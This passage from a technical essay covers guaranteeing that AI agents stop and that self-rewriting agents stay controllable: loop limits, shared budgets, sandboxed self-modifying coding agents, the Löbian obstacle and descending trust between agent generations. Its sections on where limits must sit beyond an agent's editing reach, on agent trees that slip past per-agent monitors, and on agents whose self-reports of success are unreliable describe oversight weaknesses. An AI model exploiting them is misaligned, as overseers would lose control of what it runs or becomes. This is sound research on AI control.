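| Full version with quality score | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The distance rule saved tokens without a detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more, and stopping after the first draft used the fewest tokens and gave the best quality. The full version used more than twice the tokens of the six-round loop because it had a model score every draft. The Critic's approval saved no tokens, because a loop that relied on it alone would have continued on almost every question for at least the six rounds that Shrivastava generated.

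These results favor plain caps, though the test was easy for them. HotpotQA answers are short, and a first draft often suffices. The judge was also a small model with noisy scores. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115, so later drafts were sometimes better, but none of the practical rules could identify them.

### Loops that no limit covers

A limit in the code isn't enough if it doesn't apply to the loop that runs away. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public code for this mistake. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly actions, or keeps enlarging the agent's stored state, without an effective stopping bound. In one example, a loop calls a model, adds the results of any web search the model requests to the conversation, and repeats until the model requests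 no more tools. Hou and colleagues don't count this exit as a bound because it depends on the model's output. "Infinite" here means that nothing forces the loop to end, although it may well have ended every time anyone ran it.

Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyzes a project's code without running it:

1. It translates Python code written with any of eight toolkits into a common list of facts about loops, model calls, tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits.
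2. It connects these facts in a graph. The graph includes links that appear nowhere in the project's own code, as when a toolkit passes a tool's result back to the model.
3. It looks for groups of points in the graph that can all reach one another, since every cycle lies inside such a group. It keeps those that an agent can enter and that repeat costly actions or make stored state grow.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. If an agent may take at most 10 turns but an outer loop restarts it until an evaluator is satisfied, the limit of 10 doesn't cover the outer loop.

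A language model then reviews doubtful cases and may dismiss them, but can't add new ones.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. The first four steps produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. The researchers read all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. The most common types were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). In the six false alarms, the code had limits that the tool couldn't interpret, such as a toolkit's default of three iterations.

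Precision is the share of reports that were correct, so it doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. Hou and colleagues found seven missed failures by checking reports from two other AI-based methods, and there may be more. The language model's judgments also varied between runs, and two repeat runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68. The 47 projects, about 0.7 percent of the total, are therefore a minimum. Passing IAL-Scan doesn't prove that a project's agents halt.

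Every confirmed failure lacked an effective limit, so the findings don't undermine the argument for limits. They do show that leaving limits to each developer is unreliable. Hou and colleagues recommend that toolkits set limits by default and apply them to the whole feedback path.

### Limits that multiply

When agents can start other agents, a limit on each one may allow an enormous total. Suppose every agent has 20 rounds and may start three new agents in each. One agent can then start 60 others. With three levels allowed below the first agent, the numbers are:

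| Level | Agents | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 20 |
| One level down | 60 | 1,200 |
| Two levels down | 3,600 | 72,000 |
| Three levels down | 216,000 | 4,320,000 |
| Total | 219,661 | 4,393,220 |

At one cent per round, this costs almost $44,000, though no agent has exceeded its limit.

The whole tree still has a rank, which is the total weight of its unused rounds. Each unused round at the lowest level has a weight of 1. A round one level up can add three agents with 20 rounds each, so its weight is 1 + 60·1 = 61. A round at the next level has a weight of 1 + 60·61 = 3,661, and a round of the first agent has a weight of 1 + 60·3,661 = 219,661. Each round therefore lowers the total by at least 1. The total starts at 20·219,661 = 4,393,220, which is also the maximum number of rounds.

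Without a limit on depth, this calculation has no lowest level to start from. If agents don't wait for those they start, each one still halts within 20 rounds, but the tree can grow forever, even if every agent starts only one successor before it stops. A monitor that checks agents one at a time would not detect this growth, because each agent finishes on schedule. If agents do wait for those they start, the first agent may never finish.

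A shared budget prevents both problems. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that an agent's own consumption plus the budgets it hands out never exceed the budget it received. A tracker keeps any agent that starts no others within its budget. If an agent's children all keep their subtrees within budget, the parent's whole subtree stays within the parent's budget too. By induction, the entire tree uses no more than the first agent received. Retries draw on the same budget. If the first agent receives 1,000 rounds, the tree can run at most 1,000 rounds in total, whatever its shape. The tree also stops growing, because an agent can't run without a round left in its budget.

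Keeping such a budget is harder when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a task allowed two paid actions, one for each of two workers. Worker B spends its unit. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives, so the controller treats A as failed and returns its unit to the budget. B spends that unit as well, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

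Refunds like this can also invalidate the proof of halting, because the rank rises whenever a unit comes back. An agent whose requests always time out could retry forever. In Zhu and Wang's system, the unit stays charged, however much time passes, until there is authenticated evidence that the action never happened.

### Limits on systems that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that modify their own Python code while the underlying language model stays the same. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each new version on coding tasks instead, without proving that any version halts.

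Ordinary limits bound the system. Each experiment runs for 80 iterations and generates one new agent per iteration. Agents run in an isolated sandbox with a strict time limit on every execution. If a rewrite makes an agent loop forever, the agent reaches the time limit and the experiment moves on. A fixed procedure, which the agents can't edit, stores them and selects which to modify next. Even with these limits, a single run on one of the two benchmarks takes about two weeks.

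Some other systems fix less of this procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, as making the modification procedure itself editable. A limit can still stop such a system if it is set somewhere the system can't edit, such as in the software that runs the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a similar arrangement, in which an unmodifiable part evaluates the rest and can halt it. Bounded evaluation can also restore some guarantees about what new versions do.

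### Unfinished tasks and half-finished actions

Defenders of external limits can accept that a limit doesn't show the task is done, and establish completion separately. Ye and Tan distinguish four ways for a run to end: it meets its success criteria, exceeds a resource limit, runs out of time, or is cancelled. With these labels, a user can't mistake an expired run for a successful one, although the success label is only as reliable as the criteria behind it.

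Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, address that weakness for coding agents. Their system marks a task as done only on fresh, mechanically checkable evidence tied to the current source code, not on the agent's own report of success. They counted how often a loop built further on work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 trials with a simple loop on a limited computing budget, in 14 with a comparison loop that had a reviewer but didn't require its approval, and in 2 of 1,800 with their system. The experiment covered only 24 tasks and one family of models.

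Limits also cut off runs that would have succeeded. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* warns that complex programs may reach the default step limit naturally and suggests raising it. Halting remains certain as long as the number of increases is also limited. A program that catches the error and restarts the agent with a higher limit every time can loop forever.

Ye and Tan's experiment gives some idea of how much stricter limits might reduce an agent's success rate. They ran a pair of agents on 70 programming problems, once with at most six rounds, and once with at most three rounds, a token budget and regular reports of what remained. The stricter version used 90 percent fewer tokens and solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60.0 percent, a difference of five problems. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of 70 can't rule out a real loss of this size.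 The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of the reports.

A limit does more harm if it interrupts an agent halfway through an important task. An agent that has booked a flight but not the hotel may leave the traveler worse off than if it had done nothing. One remedy is to warn the agent that the limit is near. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a program can track the remaining steps and return its current results before the cutoff.

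Databases have long handled interruptions with *transactions*, which take effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to agents. A run's effects become final only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise the system reverses or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) holds back effects on the outside world until the whole task passes validation. *Atomix* (2026) uses a travel booking to show why holding back is sometimes necessary. The flight hold is refundable and the hotel can be canceled for a fee, but the confirmation email can't be unsent, so the system should send it only once the rest is settled. An email can't be held back this way if the agent needs the reply to continue.

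Cleaning up also takes time, and the agent has already used its allowance when the limit stops it, so the monitor has to reserve some for cleanup. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every tool call and, after a failure, looks for an action that undoes each one. The number of log entries left is a rank for the cleanup, provided that retries of failed undo actions are also limited. If the system finds no undo action, however, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. The cleanup would then finish on time without correcting an email sent by mistake.

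## The case for agents that prove their successors sound, with trust that runs down

An external limit stops a self-modifying agent without examining its modified program. If a rewrite installs a harmful program, that program runs until it reaches the limit. A stricter rule lets an agent rewrite itself only after proving that the new version will do at least as well as the old one. An automatic gate checks the proof.

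This rule alone doesn't stop the rewriting, because an agent might keep finding provable rewrites. But an agent that relies on a formal theory can justify a successor that relies on a weaker theory and can't, in general, justify one that relies on the same theory. If every rewrite moves to a weaker theory, and the theories are chosen so that this can't go on forever, the strength of the current theory is a rank that falls with each rewrite, so the rewriting must end.

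### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, after which Zhang and colleagues named their system of coding agents, follows this rule. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) divides its initial program p into an ordinary problem solver, which acts on the world from the start, and a part that searches for proofs. A *utility function* defines success, for example as the expected sum of rewards over the machine's remaining lifetime. The machine stores axioms that describe its hardware, initial software, environment and utility function.

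The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof of a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher utility than continuing to run p. Once the searcher has such a proof, the machine switches at that time. The replacement may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except what is reserved for the hardware.

Because continuing to run p includes continuing to search, a target theorem compares switching now with waiting for any better replacement p might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is better than waiting. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. Strictly, the argument holds only if the axioms are sound, because consistent axioms can still have false consequences, and a false target theorem could lead the agent to make a harmful rewrite.

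The search may never find a proof. In phase i, it runs each candidate proof-writing program w for at most 2ⁱ·P(w) steps, where P(w) is a weight fixed in advance. Programs with a weight below 2⁻ⁱ don't run until a later phase. The weights add up to at most 1, so these runs take at most 2ⁱ steps in total and every phase ends. But if no target theorem is provable, the search continues through new phases forever. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which this happens. The problem solver then keeps working with its original code. The machine doesn't adopt improvements it can't prove, and guaranteeing that it halts requires something else, such as a fixed lifetime.

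### A suggester that nobody has to trust

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simpler agent that makes one observation and takes one action. A *fallback policy* gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. To improve on the default, a second component, the *suggester*, returns an action and a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returns an error, the agent takes the default.

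Even if the suggester is a learned model that nobody understands, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, as long as everything T proves is true. In the formal model, the suggester always returns something. In practice, it might search forever, so a developer would have to set a time limit and treat a timeout as an error.

Now suppose the suggested action replaces the agent with a successor of the same design. The successor has its own suggester, its own fallback policy and a verifier for proofs in a theory T′. The agent has to prove in T that this rewrite is at least as good as its current default. The proof combines three claims:

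1. If the successor always took its own default actions, the result would be at least as good as the agent's current default.
2. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its default or takes an action for which there is a proof, in T′, that the action is at least as good.
3. If there is such a proof in T′, the action really is at least as good.

Together, these show that the successor does at least as well as its own defaults, which are good enough. The first claim depends on the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove it. The second follows from the successor's code. The third is harder to justify, because it covers proofs that don't exist yet, about observations the successor hasn't made. If the agent already had a particular proof, it could go through it line by line, but here it has to accept all of them in advance. In general terms, T must prove the following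 for every property φ of natural numbers:

for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Logicians call this a *reflection principle*. It expresses inside T that T′ is sound. Properties of numbers are enough here because the model has finitely many observations and actions, which can be numbered.

### The Löbian obstacle

If the successor keeps the agent's own theory, so that T′ = T, then T has to prove its own reflection principle. Any theory with enough arithmetic that does this is inconsistent.

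The reason is Löb's theorem, published in 1955. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The following argument then works inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. A program can check that proof, so T also proves the statement "T proves L".
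2. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". From L and "T proves L", T can therefore derive φ. So if T proves L, then T proves φ.
3. By assumption, if T proves φ, then φ. So if T proves L, then φ.
4. The last sentence is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can also prove that it has proved L. By step 3, φ follows.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, T proves 0 = 1. This is essentially Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a verifier using one would accept any rewrite, however harmful, for which the suggester found a proof. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a theory would even prove that the successor's default is the worst available action, since it would prove every other action at least as good. They also show that this kind of self-trust lets an agent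 put off a task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox.

If T is instead ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it is probably consistent, but it can't prove the third claim about a successor that also uses ZFC. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*, and it affects even rewrites that look obviously safe, such as giving the agent a faster suggester without changing the verifier.

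The obstacle blocks a general argument but leaves other proofs possible. In this model, the agent could in principle run the successor's suggester on every possible observation and check each resulting proof. But it would then have to do all its successor's reasoning in advance, which leaves little reason to have a successor.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle, because a Gödel machine is in effect a suggester-verifier agent whose default is to stay as it is. It can't prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. It also has trouble proving that any change is strictly better than no change, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to find a "proof" in favor of the best possible policy and adopt it.

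Schmidhuber is more optimistic, and suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. On Fallenstein and Soares's analysis, even this is doubtful, because a faster searcher is an improvement only if the rewrites it finds are good. Schmidhuber also argues that limits on provability needn't worry us, since humans can't do much without a proof either. But the designers believe that the machine's axioms are sound, which gives them a reason to approve the successor. The machine can't use this reason, because its theory can't prove that its axioms are sound.

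### A ladder of theories

An agent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of such theories, which they credit to earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. Every theory after T₀ therefore asserts the soundness of the one before it, but none asserts its own.

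An agent that uses T₇ can therefore justify a successor that uses T₆, which can justify one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀, the last theory in the sequence. ZFC proves the soundness of some much weaker theories, such as ordinary arithmetic, so the succession could continue, but with less and less mathematics available.

Every rewrite justified this way lowers the level by at least 1, so the level is a rank for the rewrites. It doesn't limit how long each version runs, but as with a fixed limit on rewrites, the whole procedure is sure to halt if every version also has its own ranking function.

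Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times, but a designer can allow more rewrites by starting above T₇. They note that every Tₙ is consistent if one assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number that mathematicians also use to show that ZFC is consistent. Under that same assumption, an agent could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrite itself once a day for more than 2,700 years.

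However, the agent may use up levels much faster than it rewrites itself. In this model, an action includes the state it leaves the agent in, so even an action that doesn't change the agent's code has an identical successor. To prove that such an action is good enough, the agent generally has to rely on what its successor will do, and T₇ can't prove that a successor using T₇ is sound. If the agent needs a new level for every suggested action and takes one such action a second, a million levels last less than 12 days.

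### Levels beyond the finite numbers

With a finite ladder, the designer must choose the number of rewrites before knowing how many the agent will need. Indexing the levels by ordinals can postpone this choice. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces the idea to Turing, who built such ladders from consistency statements, and to Solomon Feferman, who used reflection principles. Level α + 1 adds the reflection principle for level α. A level with no immediate predecessor, such as ω, combines all the theories below it.

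T_ω therefore contains every axiom of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. For any particular n, it contains T₍ₙ₊₁₎ and so proves that Tₙ is sound. An agent at level ω that decides it needs 41 rewrites can make the first one to a successor at level 40. It can choose any finite level for that successor, but the levels then count down from there. The program in the first section that sets q to an arbitrary value and then counts it down behaves the same way.

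The agent has to choose n when it makes the first rewrite. To justify a successor that could pick any n later, it would have to prove in T_ω the single statement that every Tₙ is sound. Every proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some Tₙ. If T_ω proved that every Tₙ is sound, it would therefore prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

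Higher levels allow more choices:

| Starting level | Rewrites the agent can justify |
|---|---|
| 7 | At most 7 |
| ω | Any finite number, chosen at the first rewrite |
| ω + 7 | Up to 7, and then any finite number, chosen at the next rewrite |
| ω·2 | Any finite number, and then a second choice of any finite number |
| ω² | Any finite number of such choices, with that number itself chosen at the first rewrite |

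No starting level permits endless rewrites, because the levels are ordinals.

Beyond ω, it matters how the levels are written down. A statement about the consistency or soundness of T_ω has to refer to a description of T_ω, and Walsh explains that T_{ω+1} isn't determined until one fixes that description. Turing showed that for any true statement that something never happens, there is an odd description that lets level ω + 1 prove it. The statement is hidden in the description itself, so the proof gives no new reason to believe it. A designer should therefore fix the notation for levels in advance and not accept one that the agent proposes. Levels below ε₀ have a standard notation in which a program can tell which of two levels is lower, so a gate can check that each rewrite moves down.

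### Which kinds of trust must run out

These ladders descend by design. Whether a cleverer sequence could avoid this depends on what each theory has to prove about the next. If it only has to prove that the next is consistent, the sequence can be endless, though Walsh notes that all known examples are artificial and use self-reference or similar tricks. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, show that a stronger requirement rules out endless sequences.

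Their theorem concerns Π¹₁ statements, which have the form "for every set X of natural numbers, …", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. Many claims about halting have this form. For example, "this procedure has no endless run" is a Π¹₁ statement, even if a single step can have infinitely many outcomes, because one can encode an endless run as a set of numbers. A theory is *Π¹₁-sound* if every Π¹₁ statement it proves is true.

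Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no endless sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … that meets all of these conditions:

- for each theory, a program can list the axioms;
- each theory contains ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same purely arithmetical statements as ordinary arithmetic;
- each theory is Π¹₁-sound;
- each theory proves that the next one is Π¹₁-sound.

Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists, and suppose D is true. Without U₀, the rest is still an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound. Let F be the statement that such a sequence starts with U₁. F is a true statement that a certain set exists, so a refutation of F would be a false Π¹₁ theorem. U₀ is Π¹₁-sound, so it can't refute F, and adding F to U₀ gives a consistent theory. This theory contains ACA₀ and proves both F and the soundness of U₁, so it proves D.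 Therefore ACA₀ + D is consistent. This argument uses only ACA₀ and D, so ACA₀ + D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ACA₀ + D is inconsistent, so D is false.

The result holds for every sequence, including those that no program could produce. It also applies to the ladder above ZFC, if one considers only what those theories prove about numbers and sets of numbers.

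Pakhomov and Walsh also examine weaker requirements, where each theory proves only that the next is right about simpler claims. For the first three rows of the table, the theories need only contain a weak form of arithmetic.

| Claims about which the next theory is provably right | Example | Endless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Something never happens | The agent never deletes a file | Exist |
| For every input, something happens at some time | The program halts on every input | Exist |
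| For every input, something is eventually true for good | The agent's answer stops changing | No program can list one |
| Π¹₁ statements | The procedure has no endless run, whatever its inputs | None |

The first row is equivalent to proving that the next theory is consistent. An agent's trust doesn't have to run down if it only needs its successors to be right about claims in the first two rows, and this is the starting point for allowing endless successors. If the agent needs them to be right about every Π¹₁ statement, its trust must eventually run out.

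Because there are no endless sequences under the strongest requirement, every theory that meets the first three conditions has a *reflection rank*. This is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all such theories that it proves Π¹₁-sound. The rank is closely related to the ordinals a theory can use in halting proofs. Ordinary arithmetic proves that there is no endless descent below any given ordinal smaller than ε₀, but it can't prove this for ε₀ itself (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021, *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations*). The limit of the ordinals for which a theory can prove this is its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. The 2018 paper shows that this ordinal equals the reflection rank for Π¹₁-sound theories that contain a somewhat stronger base than ACA₀.

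On a ladder that starts at ACA₀ and adds Π¹₁-soundness at every level, level α has reflection rank α and proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α. The ordinals ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … are the solutions of ω^ε = ε in increasing order. An agent at level 7 can therefore use ranks below ε₇ in its halting proofs, but its successor at level 6 can use only ranks below ε₆, so the agent loses some of its ability to prove that procedures halt with each rewrite. This loss may not matter much in practice, since the ranks for Turing's factorial routine and the other loops in earlier sections are far below ε₀. Nobody can yet calculate the loss for the ladder above ZFC. Walsh reports that researchers haven't determined the proof-theoretic ordinal even of full second-order arithmetic, which is much weaker than ZFC.

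### Parents, children and ordinals

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without using Gödel's or Löb's theorem. He uses programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0, and a program that prints only that program names 1. In general, a program that prints nothing but names is itself a name, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose name it prints. A program that prints names for 0, 1, 2, and so on forever therefore names ω. The ranking theorem assigns ranks to states by the same rule, with next states in place of printed programs.

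Alexander's agents are highly idealized. They have unlimited time to state what they know, everything they know is true, they know every logical consequence of what they know, and a program could list all their knowledge. Alexander defines such an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal that has a name the agent knows to be an ordinal's name.

One agent *totally endorses* another if it knows that everything the other knows is true and also knows programs that list what the other knows. The endorsing agent then has the higher intelligence. Suppose a parent totally endorses its child. The parent has a program that lists every ordinal name the child recognizes, and because it knows the child is truthful, it knows the program prints only names. If the parent also knows the rule for forming names, it can conclude that the program is itself a name. The program names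 the smallest ordinal greater than all those the child recognizes, which is the child's intelligence, so the parent's intelligence must be greater.

An endless line of agents, each totally endorsing the next, would therefore give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which doesn't exist. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, applies this to artificial general intelligences that build others. He assumes that a system that builds a child alone knows the child's code. If each parent also knows that its child is truthful, the line has to end after finitely many generations. The same holds for a system that rewrites itself, if the new version counts as its child. Choosing the child at random from a known list doesn't remove the limit, because the parent has to know that every candidate is truthful to know that the chosen one is. Two parents can avoid the limit if each writes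 part of the child's code and keeps it secret from the other, since neither then knows all of it. The title refers to Darwin's view that no organism fertilizes itself for endless generations.

In the 2019 paper, Alexander presents his result as a reason to doubt an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. This reason is weak because a finite line of machines can be extremely long, and an explosion might need only a few generations. Alexander's measure also covers only one kind of mathematical knowledge. As he acknowledges in the later paper, a child with a lower ordinal may be faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems.

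A more basic objection is that a real agent need not know that its child is truthful. Nobody can prove that everything a system built on a language model accepts is true. The coding agents of Zhang and colleagues, for example, select new versions by their test scores, so Alexander's theorem doesn't limit how many generations they can have. Even in his idealized setting, an agent can print an exact copy of itself, which can do the same, and so on forever. The theorem doesn't rule this out because each copy knows the next one's code but can't know that the next one is truthful. If it did, it would know the same of itself, and an idealized agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

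Defenders of descending trust can accept this, since they claim only that a line of agents must end if each agent has the strongest grounds for relying on the next. An endless line must contain infinitely many steps at which the parent doesn't fully know the child's code or doesn't know that the child is truthful. If there were only finitely many such steps, the part of the line after the last one would be an endless line of total endorsements, which their claim rules out.

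A child can also learn things its parent didn't know. Alexander replies that if the parent were told everything the child has observed, the parent would again have the higher intelligence. But the child may still be at least as intelligent as the parent was when it built the child. In one of his examples, an agent learns from a mathematics professor that ε₀ is an ordinal. People could likewise take an agent that has reached T₀, confirm that it still works properly, and move it back up to T₇. The rewriting is then certain to end only if the number of resets is also limited. If the agent starts from T₇ each time, it can make at most seven rewrites between reviews, which may help people who want to keep control of what it becomes.

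## The case for endless successors with weaker promises

An agent that watches over a power grid has no last task. If it starts with a fixed supply of rewrites, it will eventually use them up, and after that it can't justify even an obvious repair to its own code. Moving to weaker theories also reduces what its successors can prove. Soares (2013) illustrates this in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new ones. The player always wins eventually. Ordinary arithmetic proves this for any particular height of hydra, but it can't prove a single statement covering every height. Arithmetic plus the claim that its own proofs are right can. A successor that uses a theory one level weaker may therefore be unable to prove that a procedure halts on every input.

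Some researchers prefer to let an agent keep rewriting itself forever and to require it to prove less about each successor. On this view, it may be enough to prove that the successor will never do certain harmful things, without proving that everything the successor proves is true.

### The button that nobody presses

An endless line of agents that trust each other completely can put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent either presses the button or leaves the same choice to an identical version at the next step.

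The agent considers waiting. It reasons that the next version will either press the button or have a proof that some later version will. If the next version's proofs are right, the agent reaches its goal either way, so it concludes that waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button, a failure known as the *procrastination paradox*.

The mistake is an induction with no base case. Let P(n) be the claim that version n or a later version presses the button. Version 0 relies on P(1), which relies on P(2), and so on. Each step is valid, since P(n) follows from P(n + 1), but the steps would all still be valid if no version ever pressed the button and every P(n) were false. To conclude that some version presses the button, the agent would need to prove at least one P(n) without relying on a later one.

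*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the same mistake with a parable. A mathematician proves a theorem by citing her advisor's proof, her advisor did the same, and so on back through infinitely many advisors. Although each of them has a proof to cite, no one in the chain ever proved the theorem without relying on someone else's proof.

The paradox disappears if there is a last version. If version 20 can't have a successor, it must press the button itself, which gives the induction its base case. The descending theories of the previous section provide such a last version. An agent that uses ZFC at every step also presses the button, because the Löbian obstacle keeps it from proving that its successor's proofs are right. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a way around the obstacle may bring the paradox back. They report that this happened to a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues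 that used probabilities instead of proofs.

### The Procrastination Theorem

Giving each version a different theory doesn't remove the danger. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of theories that contain ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models.

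A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects in which all the theory's axioms hold. The *standard model* of arithmetic contains only 0, 1, 2, …, but arithmetic has other models. *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) describes how to obtain one by adding a symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. A proof can use only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies all the ones it uses, so no proof leads to a contradiction. The theory is therefore consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent theory has a model. In a model of this theory, c is a *nonstandard number*, larger than every ordinary one. The numbers c − 1, c − 2, c − 3, … are also larger than every ordinary number, so a procedure with c steps left never gets down to 0 and never halts.

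One can also add the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the new theory is also consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in arithmetic will halt, although the real program runs forever. In the theory's models, the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

A theory with only nonstandard models always proves something false about the ordinary numbers, because otherwise the ordinary numbers would be a model of it. The button shows why this must happen in the theorem. Suppose version n uses theory Vₙ, and waits exactly if Vₙ proves that some later version presses the button. (These versions are idealized, since no program can tell in every case that a proof doesn't exist.) The following argument works inside Vₙ:

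1. Version n + 1 either presses the button or waits. If it waits, Vₙ₊₁ proves that some version after n + 1 presses it.
2. Vₙ₊₁ is sound, so in that case some version after n + 1 really does press it.
3. Either way, some version after n presses the button.

Vₙ has now proved what version n needs in order to wait. This holds for every n, so every version waits, even though all these theories prove that some version presses the button. In their nonstandard models, a version with a nonstandard number presses it, but no such version ever runs. The argument assumes that a program can list the theories, which is true whenever each agent in the line writes the next.

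### Complete trust between unsound theories

The theorem still allows endless series of consistent theories that prove false statements. An obvious attempt is to define each Vₙ as ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that Vₙ₊₁ is sound. Stiennon (2013) reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one series of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular.

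However, Soares explains that these theories are inconsistent. V₀ can prove that raising every index in any V₀ proof by 1 turns it into a V₁ proof. V₀ also proves that V₁ is sound, so it can prove that its own proofs are right. By Löb's theorem, this makes V₀ inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, and Vₙ now contains only the claim that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF (standard set theory without the axiom of choice), then Vₙ₊₁ is sound. For any particular n, arithmetic can check by decoding n that it isn't such a proof, so Vₙ still proves that Vₙ₊₁ is sound. But arithmetic can't prove that no n encodes such a proof, so V₀ can no longer raise the indices.

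As an unwelcome side effect of the repair, V₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. V₀ can show that it would itself be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, and from this it proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a similar series by Albert Visser, which also has complete trust from each theory to the next. Its theories are consistent, but they prove that certain programs halt that actually run forever. An agent shouldn't rely on such a theory to prove that it will halt.

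### Trust that nothing bad will ever happen

In a brief workshop note, Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the condition but weakens the claim. The theory Fₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As before, each n can be checked separately in arithmetic, so every Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. But these theories are all sound if ZFC is consistent.

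To show this, Fallenstein supposes that ZFC is inconsistent and takes the smallest n that encodes a contradiction. The axiom of Fₙ is then trivially true, so Fₙ is equivalent to ordinary arithmetic. Fₙ₋₁ is equivalent to arithmetic plus the claim that arithmetic is consistent, and so on down to F₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it also proves that if F₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

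Suppose F₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that F₀ is inconsistent, and from this prove that ZFC is consistent, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, F₀ is too. The same then holds for each later theory in turn, because if Fₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Fₙ would prove both that Fₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so Fₙ would be inconsistent as well. Since all the theories are consistent, all the added axioms are true.

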